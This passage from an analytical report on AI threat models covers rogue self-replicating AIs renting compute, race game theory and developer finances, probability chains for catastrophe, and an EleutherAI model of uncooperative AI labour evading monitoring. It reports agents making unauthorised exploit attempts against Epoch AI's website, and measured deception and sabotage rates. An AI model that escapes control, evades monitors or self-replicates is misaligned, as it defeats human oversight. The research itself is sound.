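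American export controls are an imperfect precedent for keeping chips from an AI. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China despite the controls is 29 times METR's threshold. However, the buyers were people and companies who could take possession of the chips, in a country whose government had little reason to stop them. A rented chip stays in the seller's building, and the seller can end the service at once. It is therefore easier to keep an AI from using rented chips than the smuggling figures suggest, though this doesn't apply to chips bought outright.

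SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. In such a market, a seller can turn away a doubtful customer without losing revenue, because others are waiting. Turning customers away would cost suppliers the most during a glut, when the chips could sit idle. That is also when a rogue population could rent the most computing for its money.

Governments that had agreed to slow down frontier AI might already be checking who buys chips, and could use the same checks against rogue AIs. This would help, but monitoring a few developers with enormous data centres is much easier than monitoring every buyer of a few hundred chips.

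### Faster-growing rivals and the need for a model

Another objection is that legitimate users will outgrow any rogue population. A rogue budget of $200 million would have been almost half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic now spends that much in about two days.

This is a strong objection to scenarios in which escaped AIs overtake the leading developers and build something more powerful. It is weaker against scenarios in which they attack computer networks or help people make weapons, because the number of escaped AIs then matters more than their share of the total. The legitimate users' advantage also protects people only if enough of their AI works on defence, and most of their chips will be used to answer customers' questions or run experiments.

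A rogue AI also needs a copy of its own parameters to run on rented hardware. For the best closed models, that means theft or escape, which a developer with good security could prevent, but security doesn't help once a model's parameters have been published. The obstacle would therefore last only until an open-weight model is capable enough to support itself. At today's lag between open and closed models, that would be three to seven months after the first closed model reaches that point. Defenders would still have the stronger models by then, along with whatever they had learned from testing them.

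The same timing limits how much rogue AIs would add to existing dangers. Once anyone can download a capable enough model, criminals and hostile states can use it too, and they already have money, legal identities and places to work. Rogue AIs would matter most if they did things that no human group wanted to do, or if they kept operating after the people who started them had stopped.

### Why METR gave it a lower priority

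METR did not conclude that the threat was serious enough to need its own evaluation threshold, a level of tested ability at which developers would have to add safeguards. Although METR found no decisive barrier at any one step, the whole path could still be unlikely, because a capable model has to escape human control, its copies have to grow into a large population, and that population has to add substantially to the harm that people and other AIs would cause anyway. Many of the abilities involved, such as working for long periods without help, also matter in other threat models, so tests designed for those threat models can detect these abilities.

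The field's emphasis also changed. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An agent that misuses its developer's own chips does not have to earn money, find a seller or obtain its own parameters. One per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about 17,000 H100e, well above METR's threshold. Renting that much would cost about $430 million a year at $2.82 an hour for each H100e, which an agent using its developer's chips would not have to pay. However, the developer has a better chance of noticing this agent,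 since it owns or rents the machines and can keep records of what they do.

Giving a separate threshold lower priority is therefore reasonable, provided the general tests are demanding enough and developers monitor their own systems. Doing so would be less reasonable if models became good at supporting themselves before they reached the abilities that trigger other safeguards.

### What tests have measured since 2025

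Models have become much better at the component skills of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that scores on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although the institute's evaluations recorded no spontaneous attempts at replication.

An agent that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of completing the whole path. If the path had five independent steps and the agent had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. Its chance would be higher if it could retry failed steps and lower if its failures alerted the authorities.

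The evidence on autonomous replication conflicts and all comes from older models. Uuk and colleagues graded it "speculative", even though they suspect that choosing studies partly for their influence favoured striking positive results.

More recent evidence is indirect. In October 2026, AI agents taking part in another company's alignment evaluation made unauthorised attempts to exploit Epoch AI's website, but reached no private data. The incident shows that agents can act against a real organisation outside a test, but this falls well short of supporting themselves financially. Models still don't meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in legitimate work. This does not rule out covering their running costs with simpler jobs, especially when running a copy on short requests costs only a few cents an hour.

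None of these results gives an agent's net income per chip-hour, the most important missing input to METR's model. Researchers could measure it by having supervised agents do lawful work, subtracting all costs other than chips from their earnings, and dividing by the chip-hours used. If the result stayed well below the hourly price of renting a chip, the agents could not support themselves by that kind of work. If it rose above that price, the size of the market and suppliers' willingness to sell would become the main limits on growth.

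## Do profit and competition favour the riskier choice?

In many threat models, a developer releases a model, or relies on it internally, before finding out whether it is safe. The usual explanation is competition, since a more careful company may lose to a less careful one. Game theory shows when this reasoning holds, and companies' financial accounts now give some evidence about the payoffs it depends on.

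### A race between safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

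When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Risk also depends on enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster for the team.

Suppose that no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

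s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
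| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. More teams usually increase the risk too, except when teams know only their own skill and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

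The model doesn't show that developers should hide their progress from everyone, because it contains no regulator and so information can help only the racers. An inspector who knew each team's position could enforce a common rule, which is the purpose of the audited disclosures that Lifland proposes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the participant that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices, while taste for risk alone did not explain them. However, the participants risked only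 their own payoffs, whereas a developer also puts other people at risk.

### Two developers and the payoffs that decide

A smaller example shows which payoffs matter. Suppose two developers are competing, and first place is worth 100 and second place 20 (these numbers are invented). If both take equal care, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, it comes first 80 per cent of the time. Each developer that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing. A developer that hurries against a careful rival can therefore expect a payoff of 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20), or 75.6.

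| One developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 60 | 32.4 |
| It hurries | 75.6 | 48 |

Hurrying pays 15.6 more whatever the rival does, so both hurry and get 48 each, although both would get 60 if they were careful. Any one of these changes would reverse the choice:

- Hurrying costs a developer more than 15.6 in fines, damages or lost customers.
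- Second place is worth more than about 69.
- Each developer that hurries adds more than about 29 percentage points of risk.

A developer decides whether to hurry based on how risky it believes hurrying is. If one company thinks that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk and another thinks it adds 30, the more optimistic company will hurry even if it is wrong.

Several proposals would change one of these payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model of Armstrong and colleagues to include a promise by developers to share extreme profits, which makes losing less costly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that somebody discovers a rival's unsafe conduct. If the unsafe rival is twice as fast, a safe developer normally gets a third of the market's value, but gets all of it if the rival is caught.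 A 50 per cent chance of discovery would therefore double the safe developer's expected share, from a third to two-thirds, before the cost of its precautions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the better choice, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think and racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, this would mean a smaller gap between first and second place, or a rival that stays careful only as long as its competitor does. Such a rival can make care worthwhile if the developers interact repeatedly and can see what each other does.

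### How much of the speed comes from competition?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a company to go too fast. It may want to beat its rivals, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In the paper's main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4.1 per cent.

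Ending the contest first, while each company still ignored most of the risk to the others, would close more than 90 per cent of that gap. The contest's share depends on the order, because the contest and the companies' disregard for the risk to others make each other worse. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

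These percentages describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to put half their compute into research. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies were racing, but not whether they are. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead companies to put half their compute into research.

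Gan's policy results are more useful. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. Requiring every company to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety, without limiting speed, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. In September 2026, five leading developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord could reduce risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

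### What the accounts show about the prize

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company did poorly compared with OpenAI because its models had lost some of their practical advantage.

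This suggests that customers respond quickly to which model is best, but also that a company can fall behind for a quarter and still increase its revenue by nearly half. So far, second place has been lucrative, which weakens the case for treating the market as winner-takes-all. That may change if the first company to automate its own research pulls away from the rest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves this. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry, even if it could fall behind today and still grow.

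Anthropic's profits do not give it much room to slow down. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and the company mainly blamed compute that it had bought on short contracts. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue compared with the previous quarter. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business, because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

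Other developers have also made very large commitments, including OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Google and Meta have other businesses to help pay for AI. China's leading AI firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have less income to lose by pausing, but also less to fund a pause.

### Why fixed commitments make a pause expensive

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total.

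A company that pauses research loses sales because its models fall behind. If it rents chips on short contracts, it would at least save money on them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and uses 60 per cent of it for research and training. A pause would save $6 billion a quarter if the company could cancel that part, but nothing if it had committed to all of it, unless it found another use for the chips.

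A company that pauses can still put its chips to other uses, including safety research and serving customers. It can also rent them to others, as xAI did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Such a deal is easy when chips are scarce and only one company is pausing. If every developer paused at once, many chips would come onto the market and their rental price would probably fall.

The length of the pause matters as well. As a rough illustration, suppose that Anthropic's $895.4 billion falls due evenly over ten years and replaces its present compute spending:

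Committed payments: $22.4 billion a quarter  
Other expenses at the third-quarter level: about $7.5 billion  
Revenue, if it stopped growing: $17 billion  
Shortfall: about $12.9 billion a quarter

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover that shortfall for nearly three years. On these assumptions, it could afford a pause of a few months but not a permanent halt in growth. Its actual payments probably rise over time as new data centres open, which would make an early pause easier to afford than a late one.

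A developer could stay free to pause by renting compute on short contracts, but Anthropic's filing states that this compute "currently costs significantly more". The company plans to replace it with long-term capacity, which is an ordinary way to cut costs but also makes slowing down more expensive.

Anthropic's ownership partly offsets this pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to remove directors for ordering a pause. They can still pay less for the shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests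 that some may do so because of the company's legal status. Anthropic would also still have to pay its suppliers and landlords during a pause.

### Would society hurry without competition?

The potential gains from AI are so large that a single planner with no rivals might also invest very fast. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models such a planner, who chooses how much to invest to maximise a typical household's lifetime benefit from consumption. In the model, investment buys chips and research, the resulting effective compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for further investment.

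*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models how much a planner should invest in AI. In the default run, the planner should have invested $25 trillion in 2025, about 24 per cent of the world's output. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres was heading for about $1 trillion in 2026. The model's figure is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation could produce much of that value. Spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by a year would pay for itself if the extra year produced half of what workers now earn.

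Epoch AI does not offer these results as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* also treats it with disbelief. The first year's investment falls only to about 15 per cent of output when the model allows for uncertain returns and for companies not capturing all the benefits of their research. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why real investors spend so much less. They think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little, but it could equally mean that investors know something the model leaves out.

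Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using actual investment to infer how much growth investors expect. The estimate is based on what investors do with their money, but it cannot show whether their expectations are right.

Critics disagree about whether GATE's growth estimates are too high or too low. The model assumes that AI can eventually do every task and needs no robots for physical work, which makes the estimates too high. Greenblatt, in a review for Epoch AI, objects that it in effect leaves out AI that works faster or better than any person, which would make them too low. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, also acknowledges that the model omits progress in technologies other than AI and represents improvements in algorithms with a single number.

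The most important criticism for threat models comes from the economist Golub, another reviewer. Companies that control AI research ignore benefits to other people, which leads them to invest too little, but they also ignore harms such as loss of control and biological hazards, which leads them to invest too much. They may also overspend to secure a future monopoly. The planner's optimum leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, so it cannot show that faster development would be good for society.

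GATE includes enormous benefits but no rivals or catastrophe, so its planner hurries. Gan's model leaves the benefits to customers out of the companies' payoffs and gives companies little reason to hurry except to beat each other, so competition explains most of the speed. Merging all the developers would remove that competition, but the merged company would slow down only if it took the danger seriously enough to give up early profits.

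### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones put the danger and the benefits into one calculation. In the simplest version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should continue until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

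In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual official measure, and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person. The ratio between them is about 6. Society should therefore continue until people are rich enough for that ratio to reach 10.

How long this takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly with wealth, and society should go on for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side is only 5, so society should not begin.

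A second version asks what single, immediate risk of extinction is worth accepting. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, or in the extreme case makes consumption infinite at once:

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve anyone's life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so the last column depends on an enormous medical advance.

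Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". The calculations also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends the future, should accept less risk than the table shows. Waiting is another option, if research could make the technology safer in the meantime.

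### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of life, the figure of about $10 million used by American agencies. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. The baseline case assumes that the catastrophe would happen, if at all, in ten years, and that spending a year's entire output on safety would remove half of the risk that spending can remove. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

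The optimal amount to spend on reducing AI risk depends heavily on how much the spending reduces it. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. The calculation places no value on future generations. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output.

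Measured spending is much smaller. Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 suggest that safety work takes less than 4 per cent of its total compute, or about $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter spending rate. One per cent of American output is about $290 billion. Anthropic's figure leaves out salaries, and other companies and governments also pay for safety research, but they would have to spend about two hundred times as much as Anthropic spends on safety compute to reach 1 per cent. Whether they should depends on how much further research would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

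### Why a company's answer differs from society's

A company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion could release a model early, and that doing so would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk that everyone in the United States dies. At $10 million a life, the 340 million deaths would be a loss of $3,400 trillion:

Expected loss to society: 0.1% × $3,400 trillion = $3.4 trillion  
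Expected loss to the company: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The company gains from an early release if the release earns more than $1 billion, while society gains only if the benefits exceed $3.4 trillion. The managers would die too, but counting the deaths of even a thousand staff, at the official value of a life, would add only $10 million to the company's expected loss.

Liability normally narrows such a gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This works for harms a company can afford, such as a customer's lost data. In a catastrophe, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and there might be no court to order payment. Insurance may not solve this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.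 A fine for careless conduct is better suited to this problem because a regulator can impose it before any harm occurs.

### How companies have behaved

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and replaced it with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on industry-wide recommendations and on risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

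This fits the race models' predictions, but it does not prove that profit was the reason. A company that cared only about safety might also drop a promise to pause alone if it thought less careful rivals would take the lead. Gan's result, that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, would support that decision. We could tell the two motives apart if companies were offered a binding common rule, because a company that cared only about safety would accept it even if it reduced profits.

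Companies have also accepted costs. Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. The company warns investors that the dispute may drive away other customers. Its refusal is good evidence that a developer will give up revenue for a principle, although the principle concerned how customers use a model, not how fast the company builds the next one.

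Moonshot gave up less with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. In December its model was still the closest open-weight model to the frontier. Some precautions evidently do little to weaken a company's competitive position. But the new model, which anyone can download, is still far better at hacking than the old one.

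Developers profit from some kinds of safety, because a business will pay more for a model that does not delete its files or leak its data. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall mostly on other people, and they cannot see faults that appear only in rare circumstances. Demand for reliability therefore helps most where the same work prevents both everyday and catastrophic mistakes.

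### Does hurrying cause catastrophe?

None of this evidence shows that a faster race would end in disaster. A company with a strong motive to hurry may still produce a harmless model. Armstrong and colleagues build the connection between racing and risk into their model by defining the risk as 1 − *s*, and *Against racing to AGI* states that it assumes racing increases risk.

Slower development could be more dangerous in some conditions. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time, but it also means more months with risky models in use. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent, so delay is worthwhile. If that research achieved nothing, delay would only add to the danger. Gan fitted the 64 per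 cent figure to a scenario rather than measuring it.

The effect of rushed testing also depends on factors that incentives do not determine, such as how common hidden goals are in powerful models. Suppose that rushing doubles the chance of missing a hidden goal, from 20 to 40 per cent. If half of all powerful models had such goals, the share released with an undetected one would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If one in a thousand had them, the share would rise from 0.02 to 0.04 per cent. Financial data can help estimate how likely a company is to rush its tests, but not how common hidden goals are.

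## Can the data be turned into a probability of catastrophe?

Governments and developers often want a single probability for a whole threat model. The usual method is to write the threat model as a chain of premises, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) for the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

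| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power. | 65% | Chip supply, training costs, capability trends |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Revenue, prices, competition |
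| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | Experiments on models |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Experiments, incidents |
| 5. This grows until all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | Hardware the systems could obtain, people's response |
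| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Mostly a value judgement |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith made these estimates in 2021. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

Hardware and economic data mainly inform the first two premises. Even if both were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 9.9 per cent. Carlsmith's revision must therefore also reflect more concern about a later premise or less trust in multiplying the premises' probabilities together. Evidence that such systems were unaffordable would have ruled out this path to catastrophe, but as of 2026 developers can pay for ever larger training runs and earn billions from the results. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about premises 3 to 5. Chips also matter for premise 5, because they limit how many copies of a hostile system could run,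 but how people would respond matters at least as much.

### Does a longer chain give a lower answer?

Critics object that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities lowers the result, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone might give a claim 65 per cent as a whole, then split it into five parts and cautiously give each 80 per cent. The product is 33 per cent, although the person has no new evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently and includes a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Adding that step at 80 per cent would cut Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1 per cent to 4.1, unless the estimates for later steps rose.

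The probabilities of later premises should often rise once the earlier ones are assumed true. Premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, so the developers' tests and safeguards have failed badly. An estimate made with today's world in mind will be too low. A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as people gradually handing control to systems that never seek power.

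The bias can also raise the estimated risk. Suppose people stay in control only if five safeguards all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all five work is 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent risk. Pessimists can therefore get the answer they expected by listing the conditions for safety, and optimists by listing the conditions for disaster. Estimating the risk both ways, and then as a whole, would expose the inconsistency but would not show which answer is right. Carlsmith warns that his own probabilities are subjective and apply to "imprecisely operationalized claims".

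### Two pools of AI labour

A chain of premises also treats the loss of control as a series of events that each either happen or don't. The research group EleutherAI published a model in August 2026 in which control is gained or lost gradually. David Johnston, its main author, specified the model and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics.

The model concerns the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, and tends to produce systems that do the same. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee, and also tends to reproduce itself. The model counts tasks, so one AI system can contribute to both pools. Its main quantities are:

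- *u*, the uncooperative share of AI labour, and *c* = 1 − *u*, the cooperative share
- *h*, human labour divided by AI labour
- *k*, leakage, the fraction of cooperative or human effort that accidentally produces uncooperative AI
- *p*, how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour
- *f*, the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed
- δ, the fraction of the intercepted work that is destroyed, while the rest becomes cooperative
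- γ, how fast new systems replace old ones

In the central case, people and cooperative AI leak at the same rate, and the equations are:

uncooperative work before repair: G = k × (c + h) + p × u  
uncooperative work after repair: U = (1 − f) × G  
all new work: F = c + h + p × u − δ × f × G  
change in u = γ × (U ÷ F − u)

In the last line, the uncooperative share moves towards its share of new work. One unit of time in the model is however long AI labour takes to grow 2.7-fold, rather than a fixed calendar period.

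The fixed fraction *f* depends on a contest between three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour. They are misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed (*b*), misbehaviour they have fixed (*s*), and ways for misbehaviour to escape notice (*e*):

f = s ÷ (b + s + e)  
change in b = m × (c + h) ÷ F − ρ × b − b  
change in s = ρ × b − s  
change in e = n + v × m × u ÷ F − e

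Here *m* is how productively people and cooperative AI build monitoring, and ρ is how fast developers fix what they have documented. Evasion grows because more automation creates new ways to fail unnoticed (*n*) and because uncooperative labour works on avoiding detection, with an advantage of *v* over monitoring. The final term in each line is dilution, because existing monitoring covers a smaller share of the system as it grows.

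### Why the uncooperative share settles near 25 per cent

EleutherAI starts with an uncooperative share of 5 per cent, human labour worth five times as much as AI labour, and developers having fixed about 28 per cent of misbehaviour. With these values, about 5 per cent of new work is uncooperative, so the share holds steady. If human labour became negligible and nothing else changed, about 8 per cent of new work would be uncooperative, because more of it would come from the uncooperative pool reproducing itself.

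The share therefore rises, and as it rises, evasion reduces the fixed fraction to about 19 per cent. With *k* at 0.062, *p* at 1 and δ at 0.7, the flows balance at an uncooperative share of 25 per cent:

G = 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25 ≈ 0.297  
U = 0.81 × 0.297 ≈ 0.240  
F = 1 − 0.7 × 0.19 × 0.297 ≈ 0.96  
U ÷ F ≈ 0.25

EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. Whether the model stays below it depends heavily on leakage. EleutherAI reports the first two results below, and solving its equations gives the third:

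| Leakage | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 3.1% (half the central estimate) | just under 10% |
| 6.2% (central estimate) | about 25% |
| 9.3% (half as much again) | 100% |

The 100 per cent figure is not a literal forecast, because the model leaves out what happens when the two pools are of similar size, such as open conflict between them or developers diverting money from growth to safety. EleutherAI trusts the model less above the 10 per cent line. Still, a modest error in one input is enough to change the outcome from acceptable to disastrous.

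Increasing monitoring about threefold, or making repairs about six times as fast, would also bring the central case below 10 per cent. Faster repair alone cannot bring it below about 8 per cent, because developers cannot fix what they have not found.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. In 35 per cent of runs, the share ended below 10 per cent. Among the runs that ended above 20 per cent, the median run crossed 20 per cent when AI labour was about ten times human labour. If AI labour doubles every five months, that is roughly 1.4 years after it equals human labour. In the central case, the share only reaches 10 per cent at that point, and does not pass 20 per cent until AI labour is thousands of times human labour.

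The other 65 per cent of runs do not give a probability of catastrophe. EleutherAI chose the ranges by judgement, and different ranges would give a different percentage. A world in which 12 per cent of AI development work is uncooperative would be worrying, but nothing in the model shows that people would die or lose power in it.

### Measured and judged inputs

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
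| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% of tasks | Measured, mostly outside real AI development |
| Repair rate, ρ | 1.27 | Measured from test scores in five Anthropic model reports, then converted |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Estimated from revenue, compute and software progress |
| Fraction of misbehaviour observed | 50% | Judged from loosely related tests, with a range of 30–90% |
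| Leakage, k | 6.2% | Calculated by assuming that today's uncooperative share is stable |
| Self-propagation, p | 1 | Judged, as a neutral starting point |
| Advantage of evasion, v | 2 | Judged |
| Destroyed fraction, δ | 0.7 | Judged, with little effect on the results |

The most important inputs have weaker evidence than some less important ones. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8 per cent of one model's responses and 1.6 per cent of a later one's, and Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research tasks. To estimate leakage from these figures, EleutherAI has to guess how much misbehaviour the monitors miss and assume that the true rate is constant.

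An even larger assumption is that all of this misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most current misbehaviour doesn't, but expects more of it to in future. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 per cent and the case for tripling the effort on monitoring would disappear. When a chatbot lies about finishing a task, that does not in itself train its successor to lie, so the assumption needs direct evidence, such as tests of whether misbehaviour passes from one generation of models to the next.

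Hardware and economic data enter the model through the doubling time of AI labour. Revenue growth suggests a doubling time of about seven months, while growth in computing power and software efficiency suggests three to three and a half. EleutherAI's claim that the speed of growth changes only the dates holds only if repair speeds up along with AI labour. The known kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's reports halve about every four months, and the repair rate is the doubling time divided by that half-life. If AI labour doubled every three months and repairs took as long as they do now, the repair rate would fall from 1.27 to 0.75. EleutherAI finds that a repair rate below the central value leads to full takeover if the other inputs stay the same. Fast growth in chips is therefore dangerous in this model when safety work cannot keep pace.

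EleutherAI's starting assumption that AI speeds up its own development by about 20 per cent may already be out of date, since METR's October estimate for Anthropic implies about 70 per cent. Using the higher figure would bring the dates forward without changing where the share settles.

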